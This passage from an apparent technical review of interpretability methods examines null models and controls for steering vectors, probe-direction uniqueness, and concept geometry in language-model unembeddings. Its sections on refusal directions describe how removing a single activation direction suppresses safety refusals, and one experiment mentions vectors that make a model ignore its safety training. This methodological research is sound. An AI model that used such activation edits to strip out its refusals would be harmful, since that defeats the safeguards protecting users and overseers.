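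The more consistent a direction is, the harder it is for that direction to pass this test. If the direction were perfectly consistent, with exactly the same difference for every pair, random signs would produce only multiples of that difference. These multiples are usually short, but scaling them to a fixed length or KL divergence turns about half of them into exact copies of the real vector and the other half into its negative, so the p-value would be about one half.

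Luo and colleagues computed the same quantities for 21 combinations of dataset, layer and model, all using models from two related Qwen series. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. They emphasize that this alignment does not invalidate the p-value. Validity requires that, under the null hypothesis, either member of a pair was equally likely to be the positive one. The alignment does limit what the test can distinguish, so when A is large, failing the test is weak evidence against a vector. The alignment may also explain why CAA did worst against random signs in Raj's study. Researchers can check this by reporting A and the cosines, which requires only the stored activations.

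Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls to check that their test was not too strict to be informative. They built vectors that make a model continue English text in French and vectors that make its text less toxic, and tested them in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The French vectors passed every criterion in both models, but the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek.

The tests of these controls used a different version of sign randomization, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. This cancels whatever the 16 pairs have in common, so the null vectors should be much less similar to the real one. The French vectors therefore probably passed an easier test than the one the anti-sycophancy vector failed. The real vector also has 16 positive signs in each block, so it could never be a draw from this null model, and the argument that makes a Monte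 Carlo p-value exact no longer applies. None of the passes survived a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from equally likely signs (a factor of 1.10).

### Less sycophantic or more contrary?

In the pairs used to build the anti-sycophancy vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic answer with "Yes". A vector for saying no or contradicting the user would beat the null models just as easily as a vector for honesty.

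Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways each. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, which is the result a paper on this vector would normally report. In every case except Qwen on one of the scores, steering also worsened performance by more than the permitted margin when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector for contradicting users.

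The comparison between the models reversed in free-form answers. When users were mistaken, steering raised the rate at which DeepSeek gave the correct fact by 17 percentage points, as judged by three human raters, but raised Qwen's rate by less than 2. Neither model did significantly worse when the user was right. The multiple-choice scores were therefore a poor predictor of which model would correct users in free-form answers.

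Most of this evidence concerns one behaviour and one type of vector, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the cosines after obtaining the main result. On a new set of factual claims, the vectors shifted the log odds in the intended direction in only one of three models and did not improve accuracy in any.

### When random vectors do just as well

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce four types of cognitive bias, such as the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. They subtracted difference-of-means directions from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and report reductions in biased answers of 26 to 32 percent at the best settings. They then compared each learned direction with 100 random vectors of the same length. The table shows the change in the bias score:

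| Type of bias | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

On average, the random vectors had 94 percent of the learned directions' effect, compared with 26.5 percent for the isotropic vectors in SteerCheck. The parts of the effect that depend on a vector's sign cancel across random vectors, so disturbance alone can produce nearly the whole reduction. One reason may be that the score counts answers containing a particular error, and a disrupted model may make other errors instead. In a preliminary experiment, steering at strengths of 1.0 and above left a model unable to answer ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France. The comparison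 with random vectors used a strength of 1.5, though the damage at a given strength varied with the layer and the model.

Huang and colleagues used a two-sample t-test and found none of the eight differences significant (p = 0.19 to 0.94). The test is a poor fit because it compares the averages of two samples, and there is only one learned direction in each case. Using that direction's individual answers as the sample would mean comparing variation between answers with variation between directions. Ranking the learned direction among the 100 random ones would avoid this problem.

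A non-significant difference is also not evidence that two effects are equal. The published differences and p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02, so a learned direction would have needed an advantage of about 0.04, a third of its effect, to reach significance. The test could easily have missed smaller advantages.

Huang and colleagues describe the learned directions as better than random vectors by a small but "systematic and unidirectional" margin, and conclude that the directions capture structure relevant to bias. But the table shows random vectors doing better in three of eight cases, which contradicts this description. Another of their experiments also counts against specificity, because directions learned for one type of bias reduced the other types almost as much as the matching type (0.13 compared with 0.14). In their appendix, they call both findings consistent with a general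 effect of perturbing the model, which is the better-supported reading. They could test it further by adding the directions instead of subtracting them. If bias still falls, most of the effect comes from perturbing the model.

### Vectors for other tasks

A vector built the same way for another task is a stronger control than a random vector, because it also points in a direction that the model responds to. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) includes this control in a study of *function vectors*. To build a function vector, the researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. They then add the vector to a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers and check whether the model performs the task again.

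The tasks were translating English to Spanish in Llama and converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen. An effect of 1 means the vector helped as much as copying in the activations from an unshuffled prompt at all remaining layers. All the vectors compared had the same length.

In Llama, the function vector had an effect of 0.824, while the alternatives ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the function vector's effect was 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector and between 0.612 and 0.665 for three other vectors. A researcher who tried only the random vector would have concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific.

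Only one of these three vectors came from another task. The other two were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success suggests that several vectors can restore this task in Qwen. The success of the other task's vector is the main evidence against specificity, but it is limited because Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and had selected settings where steering worked well.

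Even in Llama, a specific effect is not evidence that the vector recreates what the model normally does. The vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues scaled them down to the natural difference, the effects nearly vanished (0.017 and 0.007). Copying the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect. These results don't prove that the vector works by an unnatural route, because the natural state may be spread over several layers or tokens.

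Another experiment in the same study provides stronger evidence. Shih and colleagues trained models to write down the current state after each move in a sequence. They then edited the activation at one written state to represent a different state, leaving the text unchanged. In 80 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the rules of the task, the model then wrote the state that follows from the edited state and the next move. Edits in random subspaces of the same dimension produced that state about 2 percent of the time. When the next move changed, the model's answer changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely promoted a particular answer.

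### Tuning the strength

Researchers normally search for a strength at which their own vector works, and random vectors may do poorly just because that strength does not suit them. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength vary with the activation h:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)u

The direction u stays fixed, while the vector c and the number b are trained separately for each layer on ten examples of the desired behaviour. The table shows average accuracy over 11 tasks, such as solving problems step by step or translating without an instruction to do so:

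| Direction and strength | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe, fixed | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| Random, fixed | 22.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 32.0 |
| From a probe, set by context | 58.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Random, set by context | 46.5 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |

The probe's directions are 28 to 49 points better than random ones when the steering strength is fixed, but only 12 to 22 points better when the strength depends on context. In Qwen, random directions with a context-dependent strength even outperform the probe's directions with a fixed one. Hsu and colleagues found random directions competitive on six of the 11 tasks.

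The trained vector c has one weight for every dimension of the activation, so c rather than u may be responsible for much of the effect on behaviour. Testing the claim that u controls the behaviour requires training a new c for each random direction, just as a permutation test repeats the whole analysis for each shuffle. The probe's directions pass this stricter comparison on average, so they contribute something to the effect.

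Comparisons between steering methods also need a random-direction baseline. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that SAE features were not competitive with other steering methods. A ranking like this can't show whether SAE features steer better than random directions unless it includes random directions with equally well-tuned strengths.

### Effects through an unused path

Patching, which replaces an activation's projection onto a direction with its value from another input, can change the output through a component that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second affects the output but is always zero in practice. Patching a false statement,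 (−1, 0), with the value from a true one, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero, even though the network never uses that coordinate to represent truth. If the first coordinate is removed from the direction, leaving (0, 1), patching changes nothing. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that even intuitively good explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and they attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is reasonable, since a direction in a real network will often contain some component that has no effect on later layers. Removing that component is still a useful check, because an effect that disappears with it depends on information that does not normally affect later layers.

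## Is the direction the only one?

A direction may separate true from false statements on every dataset and steer the model better than any null vector, even if another direction does both equally well. Neither shuffled labels nor random vectors can rule out such a second direction. If thirty directions separate true from false statements, each beats the shuffled labels by as much as it would if it were the only one.

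A comparison with random vectors would miss other directions that work just as well, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular to them. If every direction in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space distinguished true from false statements equally well, even the best of a thousand isotropic random vectors would have only about 1 percent of its squared length in that subspace. The researcher's direction would far outperform all thousand, even though infinitely many others were just as good.

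### How to look for rivals

One counterexample refutes a uniqueness claim, so the natural test is to look for one. The researcher trains a probe w₁, then a second probe perpendicular to the first (w₂·w₁ = 0), then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used this kind of search in *Null It Out* to remove attributes such as gender from a network's representations. They had to repeat the removal because a new classifier could often still recover the attribute after the first round.

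Retraining with different random starting values or data is a weaker way to search for other directions than constraining the method to avoid the direction it usually finds. Without the constraint, the search finds only the alternatives that the method happens to return.

A researcher who finds a rival direction should check whether it classifies statements the same way as the first. Two probes that are each 90 percent accurate agree on between 80 and 100 percent of statements, and would agree on 82 percent if their errors were independent. If they agree on 99 percent, the two directions classify the statements almost identically, so the second provides little evidence about what else the network represents. The comparison should ideally include data on which truth conflicts with another concept, such as the prompts on which Farquhar and colleagues' probes followed Alice's opinion, because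 two probes that agree on ordinary statements may disagree there.

### Twenty probes for one concept

In March 2023, Fabien Roger published a search like this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He examined contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains probes without labels, on two models: UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model built for question answering, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. He used only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy.

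Roger first scored untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets they averaged 75 percent accuracy, partly because of how they were scored. The CCS loss does not distinguish a probe that gets everything right from one that gets everything wrong, so the evaluation flips all the answers whenever accuracy falls below 50 percent. A random probe that scores 25 percent therefore counts as 75. Without the flip, random probes would average 50 percent, for the same reason that their average AUROC is 0.5.

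The flip alone can't produce 75 percent, however, because on 1,000 statements, probes unrelated to truth would average only about 51 percent after flipping. A typical random direction in these models does separate many true statements from false ones, so the contribution of CCS is only its improvement over random directions.

Roger next trained 20 CCS probes in succession, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. Average accuracy declined only slightly. For a probe trained on all of UnifiedQA's datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 percent.

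Varying the random seed would not have revealed this, because CCS found roughly the same direction with all ten seeds on datasets where it worked well. Roger's standard for "roughly the same" is lenient, since he counts a cosine of 0.4 as quite big. In UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions, that is 13 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors, but it is still an angle of 66 degrees.

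Finally, Roger removed the difference-of-means direction instead. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance, for both CCS and probes trained with labels. Removing a probe's direction had barely changed accuracy.

Collin Burns, who had proposed CCS with his colleagues, replied in the comments. He took the good random directions as further evidence that truth can be salient, meaning prominent in the activations, though he doubted that random directions would do so well for most models and datasets. He also disputed Roger's summary that CCS beats random probes "but not by a huge margin", because going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. He said that the original paper had never claimed the direction was unique. He wanted to know whether the 20 probes sort the statements into the same two groups, in which case he would consider them equivalent.

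Roger compared the probes' accuracies but not their individual answers, so his experiments don't answer Burns's question. Another commenter suggested taking a vote among the 20 probes, which would help answer it. If each probe were 91 percent accurate and their errors were independent, at least half of them would be wrong about the same statement only about three times in a million. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would be no more accurate than a single probe.

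### Many directions can read what one removal erases

The puzzle in Roger's results has a simple mathematical solution. Suppose the activations of true and false statements form two equally large, bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, and let δ be the difference between their means. Projecting onto a probe direction w gives two bell curves. Their centres lie |w·δ| apart, and each has a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The best threshold is halfway between the centres, so

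accuracy = Φ(|w·δ| / (2√(wᵀΣw)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The absolute value corresponds to choosing the sign afterwards.

A probe does not have to point along δ to be accurate. It only needs a difference between the means that is large compared with the variation along the same direction. Many perpendicular directions can meet this condition, as a small example shows. Let an activation have 20 coordinates

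hᵢ = t + g + eᵢ

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, g is noise that all coordinates share, and eᵢ is noise in coordinate i alone. Let g have a standard deviation of 0.7 and each eᵢ one of 0.2. By the formula, a probe that reads a single coordinate is 91.5 percent accurate, and a probe that reads the average of all 20 is 92.3 percent accurate. The 20 coordinate axes are perpendicular to one another, so a search would find 20 rivals that are almost as good as the best probe.

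Deleting one coordinate leaves 19 others with the same information. But δ points equally along all 20 axes, and removing it means subtracting the average coordinate from each one:

hᵢ − h̄ = eᵢ − ē

Because t has cancelled, only the individual noise is left, and every linear probe has 50 percent accuracy. The example also fits Burns's suspicion that the probes are equivalent, because any two coordinates give the same answer for about 95 percent of statements, compared with 84 percent if their errors were independent.

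In general, removing a direction whose cosine with δ is c leaves 1 − c² of the squared distance between the means. For one axis in the example, c² is 1/20, so 95 percent of the squared distance remains. Probe training doesn't specifically favor a large c, because a probe can classify the statements well without preventing other probes from doing so.

The formula also supports Burns's reading of the random probes. If wᵀΣw is about the same for most random directions, their average accuracy is

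1/2 + arctan(s/2)/π, where s = ‖δ‖ / √(tr Σ)

An average of 75 percent requires s = 2. The two class means are then twice as far apart as a typical activation is from its own class mean, which is a very large difference.

### The direction that erases

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result that does not require bell-shaped clouds. A linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean. Convex losses include the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimize.

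One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss of the average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. So if all the classes have the same mean, a linear predictor can't have a lower average loss than a constant predictor that outputs the prediction at that mean for every example.

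Marks and Tegmark point out that, with two classes, a projection that removes only one dimension and makes the class means equal must remove the difference of means. The label may be readable from many directions, but there is provably only one, apart from sign and length, whose removal erases it from linear probes.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) found that removing the difference of means once worked about as well in experiments on gender as 35 rounds of the method from *Null It Out*. They attribute the additional effects of the 35 rounds to the lost dimensions, not to further removal of gender. So when a study repeatedly removes directions and the network's behaviour changes, the change may come from damage that has nothing to do with the concept.

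Roger's erasure result doesn't imply that there "really is just functionally one truth-like feature", although Burns took it as a sign of this. The theorem shows that the removal works the same way for any labels and any number of features. Another commenter demonstrated this with artificial data in which two separate dimensions predicted the label. Removing the difference of means still stopped linear classifiers from predicting the label.

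The earlier dataset in which 80 percent of true statements are long and 80 percent of false ones are short provides an even sharper example. Let the activations be (t, ℓ), where ℓ is +1 for long statements and −1 for short ones. The class means are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6). Removing their difference leaves only a multiple of ℓ − 0.6t:

| Statement | Share of its class | What is left |
|---|---|---|
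| True, long | 80% | 0.4 |
| True, short | 20% | −1.6 |
| False, short | 80% | −0.4 |
| False, long | 20% | 1.6 |

Both classes now average zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing and performs at chance. But the network had two features, truth and length, and a combination of them remains. The rule "true if the remaining number is positive" classifies 80 percent of the statements correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to convex losses and not to accuracy. No such rule would exist if the classes had bell-shaped distributions, but a researcher cannot tell which situation applies from a retrained probe's 50 percent accuracy.

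### A sum is not a rival

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a general argument that different vectors can steer a model equally well. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the model's outputs by approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v under this approximation.

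This requires a v₀ that works for every prompt, since J varies from prompt to prompt. The paper estimates the number of such vectors from the directions along which activations hardly vary, but acknowledges that these directions may still affect the outputs. More importantly, v + v₀ contains all of v, so although it shows that behaviour does not determine every component of a steering vector, it is not a second vector that works without v.

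The main experiment has the same limitation. It adds random perpendicular unit vectors to v and finds little change in five traits, such as politeness. When the added vector was as long as v, the next-token scores moved 54 to 105 percent as far as v had moved them. The paper stresses that this is less than the distance between steering with v and with a random vector, but swapping the vectors removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are unrelated and equally large, that distance should be √2 times the size of either effect, which is close to what the paper measured in Qwen.

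A fairer test in the same paper compares v with the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet texts steered with them received similar trait scores. Both directions may produce the trait, but the scores could also be similar because neither has much effect. The paper's table for this comparison does not include the unsteered model, so it cannot rule this out.

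### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher looked for different steering vectors with the same effect in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers per activation. He started with a vector that made the model answer in code when added at layer 8. He then trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to have the same effect on the activations at layer 16, and kept training new vectors this way, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code. On one test prompt, roughly the first 700 led to nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original.

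Could all of them work because each contains a little of one underlying code direction d? There is a limit to how many vectors can do this. If v₁, …, v_m are perpendicular and have length one, their squared cosines with d are separate shares of d's squared length, so

(v₁·d)² + … + (v_m·d)² ≤ 1

If every cosine is at least c, the left side is at least mc², and therefore

m ≤ 1/c²

At most 11 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.30 with the same direction, the cosine at which Luo and colleagues' null vectors kept 73 percent of the anti-sycophancy effect. For 800 such vectors, the cosine can be at most about 0.035.

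A cosine this small may be enough if the vectors are long. The original code vector had a length of 7, while the new ones had lengths of about 20 and stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to 7. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation by 0.7 along d. If this explains the effect, a vector that points exactly along d should produce code at a length of 0.7, a tenth of the original's length.

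The explanation also implies that about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code, which seems too many. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between d and a random vector has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035. At length 20, that gives a push of more than 0.7 along d, which should be sufficient if the explanation is right. Steering with a few hundred random vectors of this length would be a simple test.

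The rival explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16 do not respond linearly. Suppose the model writes code whenever at least one of several hundred perpendicular signals a₁, a₂, … crosses a threshold:

effect of v = the largest of a₁·v, a₂·v, …

Each aᵢ then works without any shared direction, and only the number of dimensions limits the number of rivals. One commenter similarly suggested that each vector makes the model plan to output a different word typical of code.

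Averaging the vectors helps distinguish the two explanations. If all the vectors share a component along d, averaging n of them and restoring the original length raises the cosine with d by a factor of √n, so the average should steer better. Under the threshold explanation, only 1/√n of the average's length lies along each signal (22 percent for n = 20), so it should steer worse. The average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, but averaging had also shortened it. After rescaling, averages of the code vectors did produce code, which favours a shared direction. For two other behaviours, posing science problems and ignoring safety training, rescaled averages gave mixed results. Neither explanation accounts for all of these results, but both imply that the first vector was far from unique.

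### Is there a single refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals. These experiments test whether one direction is enough to control refusal, but they do not rule out other directions that could also control it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions by training directions to control refusal instead of averaging activations. They found other single directions and also whole *cones* in which nearly any direction affected refusal. A cone consists of all the sums of a few perpendicular directions with weights that are zero or positive. The cones had up to five dimensions in the models they tested, although control weakened as the number of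 dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models.

A single underlying direction, d, could still explain why adding any vector from a cone causes refusal. Suppose d points equally along the five perpendicular directions that span the cone. Each of them has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with d, and every other direction in the cone has a higher one. If a cosine of 0.45 is enough to cause refusal, every direction in the cone will cause it. The evidence from removing directions is harder to explain this way, because removing a direction with a cosine of 0.45 would typically leave 80 percent of the activation's component along d. That modest reduction would have to be enough to suppress refusal.

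Wollschläger and colleagues also checked whether their directions work separately. Removing one often weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, so they added the stricter requirement that removing either direction leave the other's expression in the activations unchanged. Several directions met it and still influenced refusal more than random vectors did. In one small model, removing more of them together had a larger effect. These results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. However, the researchers acknowledge that they trained all the directions toward the same target outputs, which they had produced with the original difference-of-means direction. The search therefore favoured directions that reproduce its effects.

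Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that together can reliably both cause and suppress it, such that further directions add little. For refusals that come from safety training, this number was one in both of the small models they tested, in agreement with Arditi and colleagues. Different ways of computing that one direction gave comparable control, which they consider consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues. The two earlier findings are compatible because a single direction can be enough even when other directions would also work.

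The paper does not report the angles between these directions, so it is unclear how different they are. In Llama, the two successful methods were taking the average difference between contrasting activations and finding the main direction of those differences without first subtracting their average. These methods give nearly the same vector when the differences are consistent. In Qwen, a third method that does subtract the average also worked, so the evidence for a distinct alternative direction is stronger there.

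The same study found no set of up to five directions that reliably controlled refusals unrelated to safety, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request. Removing five directions had little effect in Llama and made the text incoherent in Qwen. Removing the directions for safety refusals did little to suppress these other refusals either, so the name "refusal direction" may be too broad for a direction that controls only one kind of refusal. But Wang and colleagues derived all their directions from differences between activations, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues trained theirs to control the behaviour, so a trained set of five might still succeed.

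## What do right angles between concept directions show?

Researchers who have found directions for several concepts often measure the angles between them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of arbitrary directions are close to perpendicular, so a right angle (a cosine of zero) is little evidence by itself that the model keeps two concepts apart. The null model for such a claim therefore has to produce the angles we should expect even if the claim is false, including any that result from how the researcher computed the directions.

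### A geometry for animals and mammals

Park, Choe and colleagues made an ambitious claim of this kind in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied the *unembedding*, a matrix at the end of a language model that holds one vector γ(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of its final activation with each vector, and the tokens with the largest products become the most probable. Their main test case, Gemma-2B, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and each vector has 2,048 dimensions.

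Before measuring any angles, they apply *whitening*:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the token vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. Whitening rescales the space so that the token vectors have a variance of one in every direction. The model's probabilities stay the same if the activations are transformed to match, so the original coordinates have no special status. Park and colleagues prefer the whitened coordinates because concepts that can vary separately, such as language and gender, should be perpendicular in them.

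They then ask what a vector ℓ for "animal" should do. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more probable, but it should not favour mammals over birds. Adding ℓ changes the log odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so ℓ must have the same product with every animal word. From this requirement they prove that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector. They also predict that the vectors for a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} form a *simplex* if the model can freely set the probability of each member. A simplex generalizes the triangle (three points not on one line) and the tetrahedron (four points not in one plane) to any number of points.

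The tests used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Its vector was estimated with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which gives roughly the average of the whitened vectors of the concept's words. The cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent was near zero throughout the hierarchy, and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. Without whitening, the cosines were not near zero.

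### The same geometry for nonsense

An online post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on word lists for emotions such as joy and sadness, and on lists for made-up categories, the first of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots looked much like those for animals. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended this critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, written for the 2025 ICLR conference. They replaced Gemma's unembedding with a random matrix and again found right angles and simplices. They concluded that both results are "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces.

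Their argument about right angles is exact for a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening then makes all token vectors equally long and mutually perpendicular. (Subtracting the mean tilts them slightly, but this cancels in what follows.) Take "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" as a category, with "toaster" as its only subcategory, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be their whitened vectors, scaled to length one. Averaging gives

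ℓ_parent = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3, ℓ_child = e₁

ℓ_parent · ℓ_child = 1/3, ‖ℓ_parent‖² = 1/3

The two numbers are equal, so ℓ_parent is exactly perpendicular to ℓ_child − ℓ_parent. The same is true for any parent with N words and any child whose words are a subset of them, because both numbers are then 1/N. The right angle follows from the parent's list containing the child's, whatever the words mean. Golechha and colleagues add the vectors in their example, which gives a dot product of 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. Averaging them fixes the example and is closer to what Park and colleagues do.

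Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that the relation should still hold approximately, with errors of about 1/√d, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Whitening partly guarantees this even for vectors that are not random, because it gives the vocabulary a variance of one along every direction and token vectors an average squared length of 2,048. A typical token's cosine with any given direction is therefore about √(1/2,048), or 0.022.

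But this is an average over the whole vocabulary. A thousand animal words would make up only 0.4 percent of the vocabulary, so they could have much larger cosines with one another without changing the average much. Whitening alone does not determine the angles between related words, which are the angles that matter for a hierarchy.

The critique is stronger for simplices. Five points form a simplex unless they all lie in a three-dimensional flat, which almost never happens by chance in 2,048 dimensions. In a 2024 workshop talk, Park and colleagues listed simplices as one of their two main results. The final paper refers more often to *polytopes* and defines a category's polytope as the smallest convex shape containing its concept vectors. Every finite set of vectors has such a shape, so no experiment could show that a category lacks one.

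The theory also predicts that the words of each category cluster at the corresponding corner, and this prediction could fail. The published plots show clusters, but Park and colleagues plotted the same words they had used to compute the corners. A made-up category of a hundred words would also cluster in 2,048 dimensions, for the same reason that a probe can fit any labels on its training examples. One reader of the earlier post repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their points lay closer to the centre than the animals did. Plotting held-out words would test this difference properly.

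### Do the new controls answer the critique?

Park replied to the post, agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a new version of the paper that adds several. One of them replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. Another shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "mammal" becomes an arbitrary list that is still part of the "animal" list. The table compares the reported cosines with what a short calculation gives for vectors that carry no meaning at all:

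| Control | Reported cosine | Calculated for meaningless vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept as parent | far from 0 | −0.71 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words used | close to 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, 70 percent of words used | about −0.2 | −0.24 to −0.19 |

Park and colleagues take the random parents as a sign that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimensions. But two unrelated vectors c and p of equal length do not give a cosine of zero here. They are nearly perpendicular to each other, and p appears on both sides of the comparison, so

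cos(c − p, p) ≈ −‖p‖² / (√2 ‖p‖²) = −0.71

This control rejects the hypothesis that any concept would work as the parent, but it does not address the critique's made-up hierarchies, in which the child's words always belong to the parent.

When all words are used, the right angles remain after the vectors are shuffled. Park and colleagues derive this result in their appendix. The original finding therefore gave no evidence that the model encodes meaning in these angles.

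Park and colleagues then drew 70 percent of the words independently for each concept to break the overlap between the lists. The real vectors stayed at right angles, while the shuffled vectors moved to a cosine of about −0.2. They conclude that the right angles reflect semantic structure and not just the inclusion of one list in another.

The −0.2 comes from the sampling. Suppose that the shuffled vectors are perpendicular, each with squared length d, and that the parent has N words. Averaging fewer words leaves more noise in the parent's vector, so its squared length rises from d/N to d/(0.7N). Its product with the child's vector stays at d/N on average, because the overlap between the samples shrinks too. This gives

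ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = d/N − d/(0.7N)

which is negative. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many.

Real animal words avoid this because they share a component. Their average barely depends on which 70 percent are drawn, so the noise matters less. The same should be true for arbitrary groups of animal words, not just mammals, birds and fish. Shuffling words only among categories with the same parent would test this, but the paper does not include that control. Its right angles are evidence that animal words share a vector, but they do not show whether the model represents mammals and birds as subcategories of animals.

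Two other results in the paper are better evidence against the charge of triviality. Park and colleagues first computed each concept's vector from 70 percent of its words and projected the remaining words onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members came out near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 with shuffled ones, which supports the claim that such vectors exist for most of the WordNet concepts. They also compared siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which should resemble each other because both contain the vector for "animal". Siblings had clearly positive cosines with the real vectors and were nearly perpendicular after the shuffle, so the best evidence for a hierarchy is the acute angles between siblings, not the right angles.

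Park and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the unit vector that points from "plant" to "animal". This intervention raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs. For two other pairs of parent concepts, the intended changes were 9.83 and 14.42, and the average changes among the child concepts were again small.

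These changes in log odds should also be compared with a null model. Each change is the product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so the test depends only on the geometry of these vectors and does not involve the rest of the network. If the token vectors are treated as random, two made-up categories of 100 words each give an intended change of about √(2,048 × 2/100), or 6.4, on the words used to compute the vectors. An arbitrary unit vector would also produce small changes among the children, since it shifts the log odds between two random tokens by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The intended changes may still exceed their null values, since those fall as categories grow, but the paper reports neither the sizes of these categories nor the result for made-up ones.

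### Right angles from word counts

A right angle between concept directions can depend on meaning without having the function that Park and colleagues' theory gives it. They derive the angles from the requirement that a concept vector change one concept without disturbing others. But Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtained nearly the same angles from a model of which words appear near each other in text.

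They found that words co-occur less often the further apart they are in WordNet, and that an exponential curve describes the decline well:

f(distance) = α e^(−β · distance)

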